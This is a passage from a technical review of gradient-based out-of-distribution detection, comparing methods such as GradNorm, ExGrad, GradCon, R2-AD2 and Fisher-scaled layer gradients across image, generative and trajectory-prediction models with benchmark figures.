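Their detector also does not depend on OOD gradients being consistently larger or smaller. Lee and AlRegib compute the squared L2 norm of the gradient for each set of parameters, such as the weights of one layer, and give the list of norms to a small second network. They train this network on norms from both ID and OOD images, so it can learn that OOD gradients are larger in one layer and smaller in another. With CIFAR-10 photographs as the ID data and house numbers as the OOD data, the detector's AUROC was 99.84%. This is strong evidence that the norms differ between the two datasets, but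 much weaker evidence that a house number causes a spike.

Huang and colleagues objected that training on the OOD data gives the detector an unfair advantage. For their ImageNet test, they retrained it with random noise in place of the OOD images. Its average FPR95 was 70.2%, worse than GradNorm's 54.7%. The retrained detector did better than GradNorm on textures, however (43.4% against 61.4%).

Once the second network is trained, the choice of label makes less difference. Lee and colleagues tried labels based on the classifier's top one to five predictions instead of the all-ones label. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and ImageNet pictures as the OOD data, the AUROC fell only from 96.9% to about 95%.

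Confounding labels may be more useful for adversarial images, which networks often misclassify with high confidence. Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested several attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier. For one attack, PGD, the classifier's highest predicted probability separated altered images from originals with an AUROC of 50.0%, no better than guessing. The detector based on the all-ones label reached 95.8%. Here too, the second network had trained on images from the same attack.

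### When the same target gives the opposite direction

The label determines only one of the two factors in the last layer's gradient, and the network determines the rest. When Lee and colleagues ran GradNorm on classifiers trained on house numbers, the AUROC on six OOD datasets was between 97% and 98% with a ResNet, but between 38% and 42% with a DenseNet, which connects its layers differently. An AUROC below 50% means that the OOD images tended to have the larger gradients, even though the target was uniform for both networks. If the probe used the last layer, the DenseNet must often have produced larger feature norms or more peaked predictions on OOD images than on house numbers. The DenseNet design alone cannot explain this, because GradNorm worked in its usual direction on a DenseNet that Huang and colleagues trained on ImageNet.

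Whether unusual inputs give larger or smaller gradients can also depend on which parameters the gradient is computed for. Chen (2025), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation with Vision-language models via Gradient-aware Separation*, used a uniform target with CLIP, which matches images with text. CLIP lacks the usual final classification layer, so Chen computed the gradient for a set of adjustable text prompts. Images from unknown classes gave larger gradients than images from known ones, which Chen describes as "exactly the opposite" of GradNorm's result.

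In Chen's derivation, the difference comes from an extra matrix in the prompt gradient. This matrix multiplies the familiar error *p* − 1/*C* and describes how each class's text representation changes with the prompts. Chen argues that the model spreads its probability over several classes when an image is unknown, and that the contributions from these classes add up. The argument is informal, since the contributions could also cancel. The observation still shows that a uniform target does not guarantee smaller gradients for unusual inputs once the gradient passes beyond the last layer.

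Researchers can also choose a target that makes large gradients indicate unusual inputs. *GROOD* (2023) adds an artificial reference point for OOD inputs, away from the training classes' clusters. It computes a gradient whose norm equals the probability that the input belongs with this point, so ID inputs give smaller gradients. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024) uses cross-entropy with specially generated labels and reports larger gradients on shifted test data, a result it contrasts with GradNorm. It estimates a classifier's accuracy on a test set without true labels rather than identifying individual unusual inputs.

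### Two methods with the same name

GradNorm uses gradients with respect to the network's parameters and flags inputs with small gradients as OOD, but later papers do not always describe it correctly. *DAVIS* (2026) and *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?* (2025) correctly report that OOD inputs produce smaller gradients. *GradOrth* (2023) incorrectly describes GradNorm as measuring gradients with respect to the network's input and identifying OOD samples that cause significant changes in the output.

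Other papers describe GradNorm loosely enough to mislead readers. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the gradient signals that correlate with an input being unlike the training data, but does not mention that the correlation is negative. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) cites GradNorm alongside a finding that OOD samples tend to have larger gradients, but does not mention that GradNorm relies on OOD samples tending to have smaller ones.

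The pytorch-ood library, a collection of OOD detectors, adds to the confusion. It includes both methods, but its class "GradNorm" is based on Lee and AlRegib's. In pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnorm*, this class treats larger gradients as more anomalous. It also leaves out the trained second network and adds up the squared norms instead. According to the documentation, this tends to give an AUROC of about 50% when the ID and OOD datasets are similarly complex.

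The code also applies binary cross-entropy to the softmax probabilities instead of computing sigmoids from the logits. With a label of all ones, the loss is then −Σₖ log *p*ₖ, which is *C* times the cross-entropy with a uniform target. The class therefore uses Huang and colleagues' loss, apart from a constant factor, but treats larger gradients as more anomalous instead of less. If a user restricts it to the last layer, it will rate the ordinary aubergine as more anomalous than the glove. Igoe and colleagues also describe Lee and AlRegib's loss as a cross-entropy with a uniform target, although Lee and AlRegib specify binary cross-entropy on the logits.

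The pytorch-ood library implements Huang and colleagues' method as "GradNormKL". *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnormkl* puts a minus sign in front of the norm so that a higher score means a more anomalous input, as in the library's other detectors. The code also uses binary cross-entropy with a target of 1/*C* for every class, which adds a term to the loss. In the three-class example, this raises the norm from 12.9 to 25.7 for the aubergine and from 2.0 to 3.3 for the glove. The aubergine still has the larger norm, but a threshold set with the original formula would no longer fit.

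## Whether gradients add anything to features and outputs

A network computes its features and probabilities in the forward pass, which turns an input into a prediction. Computing a gradient normally takes a second step, backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers from the loss. In the last layer, however, the L1 norm of the gradient equals the feature norm multiplied by a term that depends on the probabilities and the target. Igoe and colleagues therefore objected that if a gradient-based detector works because of those two quantities, an engineer can multiply them without computing a gradient, and the detector's success is no evidence that gradients add information.

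The objection was tested with probes on frozen image classifiers. The later benchmarks described below also use frozen classifiers, so none of these results measures a real weight update.

### Two output terms

GradNorm's output term, Σₖ |*p*ₖ − 1/*C*|, is twice the total variation distance between the predicted probabilities and a uniform distribution. Both this term and the feature norm tend to be larger for familiar images, so the two factors reinforce each other.

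The output term of ExGrad, Igoe and colleagues' average over the possible labels, is Σₖ *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ). If each class is a yes-or-no question, this is the sum of the variances of the answers. It is small for a confident prediction, so unusual inputs should have larger ExGrad scores if their predictions are less confident. But their feature norms tend to be smaller, which lowers the score. On the supermarket scale, the glove's output term is 0.62 and the ordinary aubergine's is 0.039, a ratio of almost 16. The glove's smaller feature norm reduces the ratio of their ExGrad scores to about 9.

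### Tests on small images

Igoe and colleagues used classifiers trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) or small photographs (CIFAR-10). They treated each classifier's own dataset as in-distribution and each of the other two as out-of-distribution, which gave six pairings. They used 10,000 test images from each dataset.

| Score | Gradient used | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm's output term alone | None | 93.5% |
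| ExGrad's output term alone | None | 93.3% |
| ExGrad | All layers | 92.6% |
| ExGrad | Last layer | 92.5% |
| GradNorm | Last layer | 90.6% |
| GradNorm | All layers | 89.2% |

The output terms did best on average, but their lead over ExGrad was less than a percentage point, and the results varied much more than that between pairings. Each output term beat the corresponding last-layer score on five of the six pairings. The exception for GradNorm was CIFAR-10 against house numbers, where including the feature norm raised the AUROC from 94.8% to 99.5%.

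Only gradients from all layers could add information that the features and outputs lack. Igoe and colleagues computed seven gradient scores twice, once using all layers and once using only the last. Using all layers raised the mean AUROC of three scores by at most 1.1 percentage points and lowered that of the other four by up to 2.5 points.

Gradients look slightly better on individual pairings. An all-layer score had the highest AUROC on three of the six. For example, with house numbers as the ID data and handwritten digits as the OOD data, the best all-layer score reached 86.2%, compared with 84.8% for the best last-layer score and 81.3% for the better output term. But no single score was highest on all three pairings, and with so many candidates some would come first by luck.

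### Tests on ImageNet

The feature norm mattered more on ImageNet. Igoe and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test on which GradNorm had made its name, with the same four OOD collections. They combined the feature norm with several output scores, including the energy score:

energy = log Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ)

In this form, familiar images tend to have *higher* energy. Energy alone had an average AUROC of 82.7%, and multiplying it by the feature norm raised this to 87.9%. GradNorm reached 86.4%, and its output term alone reached 81.6%. The product of feature norm and energy beat GradNorm on all four OOD collections without using a gradient.

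Igoe and colleagues suggest that large networks more often make confident predictions on OOD images, so a detector needs to use the features as well as the output. Of the other norms they tried, one of order 0.3 raised the AUROC of the energy product to 91.7%. This norm favors inputs that activate many features moderately over inputs that activate a few strongly. They acknowledge that they chose it on the test images, so the figure is probably too optimistic.

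ExGrad did much worse, with an AUROC of 69.4%, although it had been the best gradient score on small images. Its opposing factors may be part of the reason, since its output term alone reached 79.9%. But they can't be the whole reason, because when Igoe and colleagues reversed the output term so that both factors would be larger for familiar images, the product still reached only 74.8%. They could not explain this, but suspected that it was related to the increase from 10 classes to 1,000.

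These results are strong evidence against inferring from GradNorm's success that the gradient is responsible for it. A detector can use a gradient and perform well for other reasons.

### BatchGrad and the missing features

Igoe and colleagues also wanted to test the feature-extraction hypothesis, which holds that an unusual input gives a large gradient because the network lacks features for it. They pointed out that GradNorm does not test this hypothesis properly. Its loss measures how far the network's prediction for one input is from uniform and puts no constraint on predictions for other inputs, so the network could reduce the loss without learning any new features.

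Their alternative, BatchGrad, adds one training image from each class, with its correct label, to the loss for the test input:

BatchGrad = Σᵧ *p*ᵧ ‖∇[loss(*x*, *y*) + Σᵢ loss(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)]‖₁

Here *x* is the test input, *y* runs over its possible labels, the *x*ᵢ are the training images, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The formula is meant to measure how hard it would be to learn the new input while still classifying the familiar images correctly. If missing features cause large gradients, the version that uses all layers should detect OOD inputs better than the last-layer version, because the earlier layers extract most of the features.

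Instead, the all-layer version did worse, with a mean AUROC of 78.7% against 92.5% for the last-layer version, and Igoe and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis does not explain why gradient-based detectors work.

The large difference in the averages comes from a single classifier. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the all-layer version fell to about 50% on both pairings, no better than guessing, and Igoe and colleagues do not explain why. On the other four pairings, the all-layer version averaged 92.9% and the last-layer version 92.8%, so including the earlier layers made little difference on average. That still counts against the hypothesis, but less strongly than the overall averages do.

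The design also has a problem. The gradient of a sum of losses is the sum of their gradients, and a well-trained classifier has almost no error on its training images, so those images should add almost nothing to the gradient and leave BatchGrad close to ExGrad. The last-layer results fit this, since the two scores differ by at most 1.1 percentage points on any pairing. A gradient measures only the slope at the current parameters, so it can't show whether learning to recognise a glove would later make the network worse at recognising bananas. A researcher would have to update the network and test it again to find out.

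BatchGrad is therefore weak evidence about missing features in general. The comparisons with forward-pass scores are more convincing, but they cover only some detectors and leave out Lee and AlRegib's, which relies on a second, trained network.

### True labels in a live system

None of these experiments used true labels for the test inputs, but part of the objection still applies to a system that learns from such labels. Once the true label is known, an engineer can calculate the L1 norm of the last-layer gradient from the feature norm and the loss. The gradient for the purple-lit banana jumped when the customer corrected the scale, but the loss would have jumped too.

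Igoe and colleagues object to gradients partly because backpropagation takes computation, but a live system that keeps learning has to compute gradients anyway, so the practical case for avoiding them is weaker there. Their results also leave open whether gradients from earlier layers, computed with true labels, would provide any information that the loss and features do not.

### GradNorm on later benchmarks

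GradNorm led its field in 2021, but later comparisons are less favorable. Researchers now often use *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark that evaluates nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. Studies based on it distinguish near-OOD images, whose categories resemble those in the training data, from far-OOD images, whose categories differ more. The four image collections behind GradNorm's 2021 results did not include SSB-Hard or NINCO, the two near-OOD collections usually used with ImageNet.

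*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tests 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, using near-OOD and far-OOD images as well as digits, clothing and synthetic patterns. Krumpl et al. count GradNorm, the only gradient-based detector, among the weaker performers. The two detectors with the best average ranks do not require gradients. SCALE, which rescales the features before computing the energy, averaged 5.15 out of 21, and GRAM, which compares statistics of the activations in many layers, averaged 6.54.

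By November 2026, some comparisons left gradients out altogether. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared 18 detectors on OpenOOD v1.5 data, and all of them worked from features, logits or probabilities. Four of their results with ImageNet as the ID data show how much harder near-OOD images are:

| Detector | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
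|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted probability | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| CADRef | 79.6% | 96.3% |
| SCALE | 81.4% | 96.5% |

CADRef compares an input's features with those typical of its predicted class. CADRef and SCALE have almost solved far-OOD detection but still make many mistakes on near-OOD images. Their rankings also depend on the dataset. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, SCALE's near-OOD AUROC was 82.6%, compared with 88.0% when the highest predicted probability was used as the score.

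A modified product of feature norm and energy has performed well. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) caps each feature at a threshold, sums the capped features and multiplies the total by the energy. The features of a ResNet-50 are never negative, so without the cap the total would be the L1 feature norm. On the four OOD collections used to evaluate GradNorm, Catalyst raised the average AUROC of a ResNet-50 from 87.1% for energy alone to 93.2%, and cut the FPR95 from 57.5% to 28.4%. The gains were again smaller on near-OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and the similar photographs of CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, Catalyst improved only marginally on SCALE.

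Hassan and colleagues also found useful information that the feature vector omits. Each feature is the average of a grid of activations covering different parts of the image. A version of Catalyst that used the largest activation in each grid reached 97.1% with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, compared with 95.7% for the version that used the averages. A detector can therefore use information missing from the final features and outputs without using gradients.

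### How the training recipe changes the ranking

A detector's rank may change from one network to another, even if both have the same design and training images. Krumpl and colleagues' 56 networks differed only in training method. The interaction between detector and network, meaning how much the detectors' relative performance depended on the network, accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 7% for the choice of detector alone. Without the near-OOD images, on which most detectors struggle, the interaction accounted for about a third of the variation.

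GradNorm had its best or nearly best results on the network trained with the original ResNet-50 recipe. Krumpl and colleagues see the same pattern in several other detectors, including SCALE, and suspect that researchers developed them around that recipe.

Newer training recipes can make a classifier more accurate but an OOD detector worse. TorchVision 2, for example, raised accuracy on ImageNet from 76.2% to 80.9%. It uses MixUp, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, and label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 1. With photographs of plants and animals as the OOD data, the FPR95 of a detector based on the highest logit rose from 30.6% under the original recipe to 77.5% under TorchVision 2. The FPR95 of ReAct, which caps unusually large features before computing the energy, rose from 16.8% to 88.6%.

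These recipes could weaken both of GradNorm's factors. Blended labels and label smoothing discourage probabilities close to 1, so even familiar images may get less peaked predictions. Krumpl and colleagues also found that feature norms shrank sharply under TorchVision 2 and that far more features were close to zero. Shrinking every feature vector by the same proportion would not change how GradNorm ranks the images, but the usual difference between the activations of familiar and unfamiliar images also changed.

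Detectors that depend less on the size of activations performed more consistently across networks. GRAM's AUROC was on average only 1.7% lower on the other networks than on the original. Krumpl and colleagues found a similar contrast in a small test on four vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

This limits what the earlier comparisons can show about GradNorm and other detectors. Igoe and colleagues used one classifier for each in-distribution dataset, so a different training recipe might have changed how the detection scores ranked. Their algebra would still hold, because it applies to any network whose last layer has this form. If a system keeps learning, its features and outputs also change, so the best detector at launch might not remain the best.

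### What a norm leaves out

Defenders of gradients can reply that a norm discards most of the information in a gradient. Suppose an ordinary aubergine has the features (7, 3, 0, 0), a glove has (0, 0, 3, 7), and the scale makes the same prediction for both. Their last-layer gradients have identical norms, but the large entries belong to different weights, so a detector that used the whole gradient could tell the two apart.

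In the last layer, the gradient adds no information to the features and outputs once the target is fixed. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the gradient of the last weight matrix has about two million entries, but 2,048 features and 1,000 probabilities determine all of them. A detector that used the features and probabilities could therefore compute any score based on this gradient, including scores that use its direction.

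The case that gradients add information is stronger for earlier layers. There the gradient combines the activations entering a layer with the error passed back from the layers above. That error depends on the later weights and on which units are active, so the final features and outputs don't generally determine it. An engineer could in principle still calculate the gradient from the input, the network and the target, so what matters in practice is whether the gradient puts that information into a form a simple detector can use.

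Igoe and colleagues accept that gradients may contain useful information, but they argue that existing methods had used only information that was easier to obtain in other ways. Since then, researchers have developed several detectors that use more than the gradient's overall norm. Lu and colleagues list GradOrth, which projects gradients onto a small set of directions, and GAIA, which looks for abnormal patterns in individual channels of the network. They also describe S&I, whose designers found that ordinary gradients did not separate the inputs well enough, so it accumulates gradients along a path using adversarially altered images.

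Good results from these methods would not be enough to answer the objection, because the benefit might come from using more layers rather than from using gradients. GRAM also uses many layers but needs only the forward pass. A fair test would compare a gradient-based detector with a forward-pass detector using the same layers of the same networks, and would include networks with different training recipes.

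## Gradients from losses that need no label

A classifier's loss requires a true label or a substitute, but other networks have losses that can be computed from the input alone, as soon as it arrives. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input, a generative model is trained to give realistic inputs a high probability, and a forecasting model can predict the later part of a recording from the earlier part. Google's *Titans* memory module learns from such a loss while in use, but the detectors described here use only probe gradients.

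### Reconstruction

An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that list. Its loss is the reconstruction error, for example the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. In *Novelty Detection Through Model-Based Characterization of Neural Networks* (2020), Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues apply the missing-features argument to this loss. An autoencoder trained on handwritten 0s can rebuild the curves of a 5 but not its straight strokes, so they expect the 5 to give a larger gradient than a 0.

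They checked this on a variational autoencoder, which also keeps its compressed lists close to a standard normal distribution. After they trained it on 5s, the L2 norm of the gradient in the decoder's first layer separated 5s from other digits better than the reconstruction error did. For their main results, they gave the whole gradient of one decoder layer to a small classifier trained to tell ordinary images from the same images with added noise. They treated one class at a time as normal and the others as anomalies. The average AUROC was 95.3% on handwritten digits, 91.8% on pictures of clothing and 58.2% on CIFAR-10 photographs.

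Classifiers trained in the same way on reconstruction errors reached 23.0%, 81.8% and 54.2%. The 23.0% is far worse than guessing, which suggests that noisy images were a poor substitute for other digits in that comparison, so the gradient's advantage on digits is probably exaggerated. On photographs, both methods were close to useless.

In a second paper, Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropagated Gradient Representations for Anomaly Detection*, introduced GradCon, which changes how the autoencoder trains. Besides reducing the reconstruction error, training rewards each decoder layer for producing gradients that point the same way as the average of its earlier ones. GradCon measures this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The anomaly score is then:

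score = reconstruction error − β × average cosine similarity

The average runs over the decoder's layers, and β is a fixed weight. An ordinary image should give a gradient that lines up with those from training, while an anomaly should not. Cosine similarity ignores gradient size, so GradCon can flag an input that causes no spike. An engineer can't add GradCon to a finished network, because the network has to learn the alignment during training.

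When one CIFAR-10 class at a time was treated as normal, the cosine term alone had an AUROC of 66.1%, compared with 56.4% for the reconstruction error of an ordinary autoencoder. The combined score reached 66.4%, compared with 65.7% for the best competing method. It used about 231,000 parameters, while several competing methods used more than six million. The cosine term helped most on photographs of traffic signs in bad conditions. In rain, its AUROC was 61.2 percentage points higher than that of the ordinary reconstruction error. The reconstruction error's AUROC was therefore at most 38.8%, so the autoencoder generally reconstructed rainy pictures more accurately than the clear ones it had trained on.

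GradCon did less well in a test by other researchers. In *R2-AD2*, Schulze, Sperl and colleagues (2022) ran it on ten datasets, mostly tables of numbers on problems such as card fraud and network attacks. Its mean AUROC was 75%, against 83% for the reconstruction error of an ordinary autoencoder, which did better than GradCon on eight of the ten datasets.

### A sequence of raw gradients

Schulze and colleagues built their own detector, also called R2-AD2, because they thought that reducing a gradient to a norm or a cosine discards too much information. They train an autoencoder on normal data and save copies of it after 10, 15 and 20 epochs (passes through the data). For each test input, they compute the full gradient of the reconstruction error in all three copies. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence item by item, takes the three gradients in order and outputs an anomaly score between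 0 and 1.

Schulze and colleagues call this sequence "temporal" in the sense that it shows how the gradient for one input changes over the autoencoder's training. It contains no information about the inputs that arrived before that one. A system that keeps learning could store old copies of itself and compute the same sequence, although it would use only the newest copy's gradient for its updates.

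The recurrent network also needs examples of anomalies. Schulze and colleagues trained it on normal samples, random noise and up to 100 real anomalies. Its mean AUROC was 93% when the test contained the same types of anomaly as the training data. DevNet, which also learns from known anomalies but uses no gradients, reached 92%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

On the seven datasets where the test could include further types of anomaly, R2-AD2 averaged 87%, DevNet 83% and the plain reconstruction error 80%, again without a significant difference. But on a dataset of forest types, R2-AD2's AUROC fell from 84% to 64% when new types appeared, while the reconstruction error, which needs no examples of anomalies, scored 76%.

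A³, an earlier detector, has a similar alarm network but uses an autoencoder's activations instead of its gradients. Its AUROC averaged 86% on known types, seven points less than R2-AD2's. But A³ uses only one copy of the autoencoder, while R2-AD2 uses copies from several stages of training. When Schulze and colleagues restricted R2-AD2 to one copy, its AUROC dropped by 6%, to about 87%. Most of its lead over A³ may therefore come from the additional copies, which a detector based on activations could also use.

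### Why unfamiliar images can be more likely

The likelihood of an input is the probability or probability density that a generative model assigns to it, and a higher likelihood means a lower loss. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, were among the first to report that models trained on CIFAR-10 have a lower loss on house numbers than on new CIFAR-10 images. When they trained Glow, a generative model that can calculate likelihood exactly, on CIFAR-10, its loss averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 on house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Each dimension is one of an image's 3,072 colour values.

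Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference, and the gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have removed it. When the datasets were swapped, however, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the lower loss on house numbers to their pixel values, which sit inside the range of the CIFAR-10 images, with a similar average but less variation. For example, suppose a model of a single number has learned a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that its loss on a value *x* is *x*²/2 plus a constant. Values from the training distribution have an average *x*² of 1 and an average loss of 0.5 above the constant. Values from a narrower distribution, with the same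 mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, stay closer to the center, so their average *x*² is 0.25 and their average loss is only 0.125 above the constant. The model therefore gives them a higher likelihood on average.

The total pixel variance of the house numbers is 11% to 21% lower than CIFAR-10's, depending on the colour channel. Nalisnick and colleagues' derivation is approximate and covers only a simplified version of Glow, but they tested its prediction by moving pixel values closer to mid-grey, and the likelihood rose for both datasets, as predicted. Images of a single constant colour had the lowest loss they reported for the CIFAR-10 model, 0.59 bits per dimension. If the supermarket scale used such a model, an image of a sleeve covering the lens could be scored as more normal than any image of a banana.

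The likelihood of an image also depends on how its colours are encoded. The same picture can be stored as amounts of red, green and blue (RGB) or as hue, saturation and value (HSV), and converting between them stretches some regions of colour space and shrinks others. Dauncey and colleagues calculated this effect for 20 CIFAR-10 images and found that it ranged from 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension, which is large compared with the gap of 1.07 between CIFAR-10 and the house numbers. Changing the colour format could therefore change which images a likelihood threshold flags.

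The gradient avoids this problem. If *J*(*x*) is the factor by which the conversion stretches space around the image *x*, then:

log *p*(*x* in HSV) = log *p*(*x* in RGB) − log *J*(*x*)

The last term depends on the image but not on the model's parameters, so its derivative with respect to those parameters is zero and the gradient is the same in both formats.

Researchers have also tried to repair the likelihood itself. The typicality test, which Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in later work, flags an input if its likelihood is unusually low or unusually high:

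typicality score = |log *p*(*x*) − average log *p* on held-out normal data|

This catches house numbers, but *Per-Sample Gradients Show What Your Generative Model Knows* points out that almost all photographs of celebrity faces fall within the normal range of a CIFAR-10 model. The post's example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time shows the same weakness. A run of 6,000 heads followed by 4,000 tails has an ordinary likelihood, even though it looks nothing like a series of independent flips.

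Researchers are still working on this problem. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls it the likelihood paradox and lists several repairs other than gradients, including dividing by a second likelihood and correcting for image complexity. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to modeling raw images. When they applied a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, to features from a pre-trained encoder, its likelihood detected OOD inputs about as well as leading methods.

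### The Fisher information matrix as a scale

Dauncey and colleagues start from the score vector, the gradient of one input's log-likelihood with respect to the parameters. It is the gradient of the loss with the sign reversed, so the two have the same norm. The L2 norm of the whole vector was a poor measure because gradients in different layers of the same network differed in size by orders of magnitude, so a few layers with large gradients can mask a change in all the others.

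The gradient's raw size is also partly arbitrary. An engineer could divide a parameter by ten and have the network multiply it by ten before using it. The model's predictions would stay the same, but the gradient for that parameter would become ten times larger.

The Fisher information matrix corrects for such differences in scale. If *s*(*x*) is the score vector for an input *x*, laid out as a column, the matrix and the corrected size are:

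*F* = average of *s*(*y*)*s*(*y*)ᵀ over samples *y* that the model generates

size² = *s*(*x*)ᵀ *F*⁻¹ *s*(*x*)

Each diagonal entry of *F* is the average squared gradient of one parameter, and each other entry shows how the gradients of two parameters vary together. Multiplying by the inverse, *F*⁻¹, therefore scales each gradient relative to its usual size and accounts for these relationships.

Suppose a model has two unrelated parameters, whose gradients are typically about 100 and 0.1 in size. A strange input gives gradients of 110 and 0.5. The L2 norm is about 110, which looks ordinary because the first gradient dominates it, even though the second is five times its usual size. The Fisher scale divides each gradient by its typical size, so the squared size is 1.1² + 5² = 26.2, compared with an average of 2 for ordinary inputs, one for each parameter.

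The full matrix is too big to store for a real network. For the Glow model used by Dauncey and colleagues, which has 44 million parameters, it would need about 7,700 terabytes. They computed small pieces of it and found that the diagonal entries were on average about five times the size of the others, so they ignored the relationships between parameters and treated all parameters in a layer as having the same typical gradient. The corrected size for a layer is then just the L2 norm of its gradient times a constant.

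This approximation is rough because each diagonal entry shares its row with many smaller entries, whose combined effect can matter even if no single one does. It still gives each layer its own scale, which is the main benefit.

The detector works in three steps. It computes *f*ⱼ, the squared L2 norm of the gradient in layer *j*, for every layer. On held-out normal images, it records the mean *μ*ⱼ and standard deviation *σ*ⱼ of log *f*ⱼ. It then scores a new image by how far its layers are from these means, leaving out terms that are the same for every image:

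score = Σⱼ (log *f*ⱼ − *μ*ⱼ)² / (2*σ*ⱼ²)

Because of the square, a layer counts as anomalous if its gradient is unusually large or small. If log *f*ⱼ normally averages 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, values of 5 and 3 both add 2 to the score. Gradient norms were generally larger for OOD images, but the detector does not rely on that, so even if it performs well, an alarm that looks only for spikes may not. The sum also treats the layers as independent. Dauncey and colleagues found that neighbouring layers were strongly correlated, though the correlation faded quickly with distance.

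### Where it beats the typicality test

Dauncey and colleagues used five image collections: CIFAR-10, house numbers, traffic signs, celebrities' faces, and ImageNet32, which contains small versions of ImageNet photographs. They trained a Glow model and a diffusion model on each collection and tested each model against the other four, which gave 20 pairings for each type of model. A diffusion model's full likelihood takes too long to calculate, so they used only the part of its loss that measures how well it removes the last trace of noise.

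| Model and input | Mean AUROC, layer gradients | Mean AUROC, typicality |
|---|---|---|
| Glow, single images | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Glow, groups of five | 96.9% | 84.5% |
| Diffusion, single images | 72.6% | 70.4% |
| Diffusion, groups of five | 87.9% | 81.3% |

With Glow and single images, the gradient method beat typicality on 17 of the 20 pairings. The gain was largest for the model trained on traffic signs, where the AUROC on house numbers rose from 34.7% to 98.6%. With the diffusion model, the gradient method won only ten pairings. On the pairing that made the likelihood paradox famous, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and house numbers as the OOD data, its AUROC was 55.7%, little better than guessing, while typicality reached 90.1%. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that the method does better with Glow because Glow has 1,353 layers and the diffusion model has 276.

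The method also performed poorly when the training data were varied. With Glow trained on ImageNet32, the method's AUROC on single images was 43.8% for CIFAR-10 and 30.0% for celebrities' faces. Dauncey and colleagues reply that no meaningful boundary separates CIFAR-10 from ImageNet32, since both contain everyday photographs. That defence is fair for CIFAR-10 but less convincing for a collection made up entirely of faces.

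Testing images in groups of five improved detection a great deal because the method adds the five gradients before taking the norm. The noise in the gradients partly cancels, while the contributions from any learnable structure the images share add up. But all five images in a group came from the same dataset, so a live system that receives one unusual image among many ordinary ones would not get this benefit.

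Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with immature Models*, repeated the experiment with Glow and got very different results for the model trained on ImageNet32. Their fully trained model separated single pictures of faces from ImageNet32 images with an AUROC of 99.98%, compared with 30.0% for Dauncey and colleagues. For CIFAR-10 images, the AUROCs were 99.96% and 43.8%. The two teams' results were much closer for Glow trained on CIFAR-10, and both were poor on faces. Both teams used the same scoring idea and the same type of model, so the large disagreement on ImageNet32 suggests that the details of training matter as much as the method.

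Montazeran and Köthe's main finding is that a model can be useful for detection before it finishes training. Their house-number model recognised single CIFAR-10 images as OOD with an AUROC of 97.7% after ten epochs, but only 92.4% after all 250. They think the method relies on simple features such as textures and dominant colours, which a model learns early. The best stopping point varied between datasets, and an engineer without OOD examples would have no direct way to find it. A model that keeps learning after deployment might likewise get worse at detection as it improves at its task.

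### Forecasting the past

Self-driving cars use trajectory predictors, networks that predict where a nearby vehicle will go next from its recent path. The correct answer is known only after the vehicle has moved, which may be too late for a warning. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, avoid this delay by splitting the observed path in half. They freeze the predictor's encoder and train a new decoder to forecast the second half from the first. The system has already observed the second half, so it can compute the loss immediately.

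The decoder outputs several possible paths, each with a probability and a measure of uncertainty. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability density that this forecast gives to the path the vehicle took. The anomaly score is the L2 norm of the gradient of this loss with respect to *h*, the activations that enter the decoder's last layer:

score = ‖∂loss/∂*h*‖₂

De Vita and colleagues tested it on Shifts, a collection of recorded driving scenes. The OOD scenes came from cities or weather conditions missing from the training data. They also tried gradients with respect to other quantities, and two other training tasks, which were to rebuild the whole path and to fill in randomly hidden points.

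| Training task | Loss itself | Gradient, all parameters | Gradient, encoder's output | Gradient, input to last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast the second half | 51.0% | 58.7% | 60.2% | 71.3% |
| Rebuild the whole path | 50.0% | 57.3% | 56.3% | 50.6% |
| Fill in hidden points | 49.0% | 57.5% | 56.1% | 50.5% |

The loss was no better than guessing in any row, so the gradient carried information that the loss did not. The best score, about 71%, is modest but well above the 56.8% of the strongest earlier method in the comparison.

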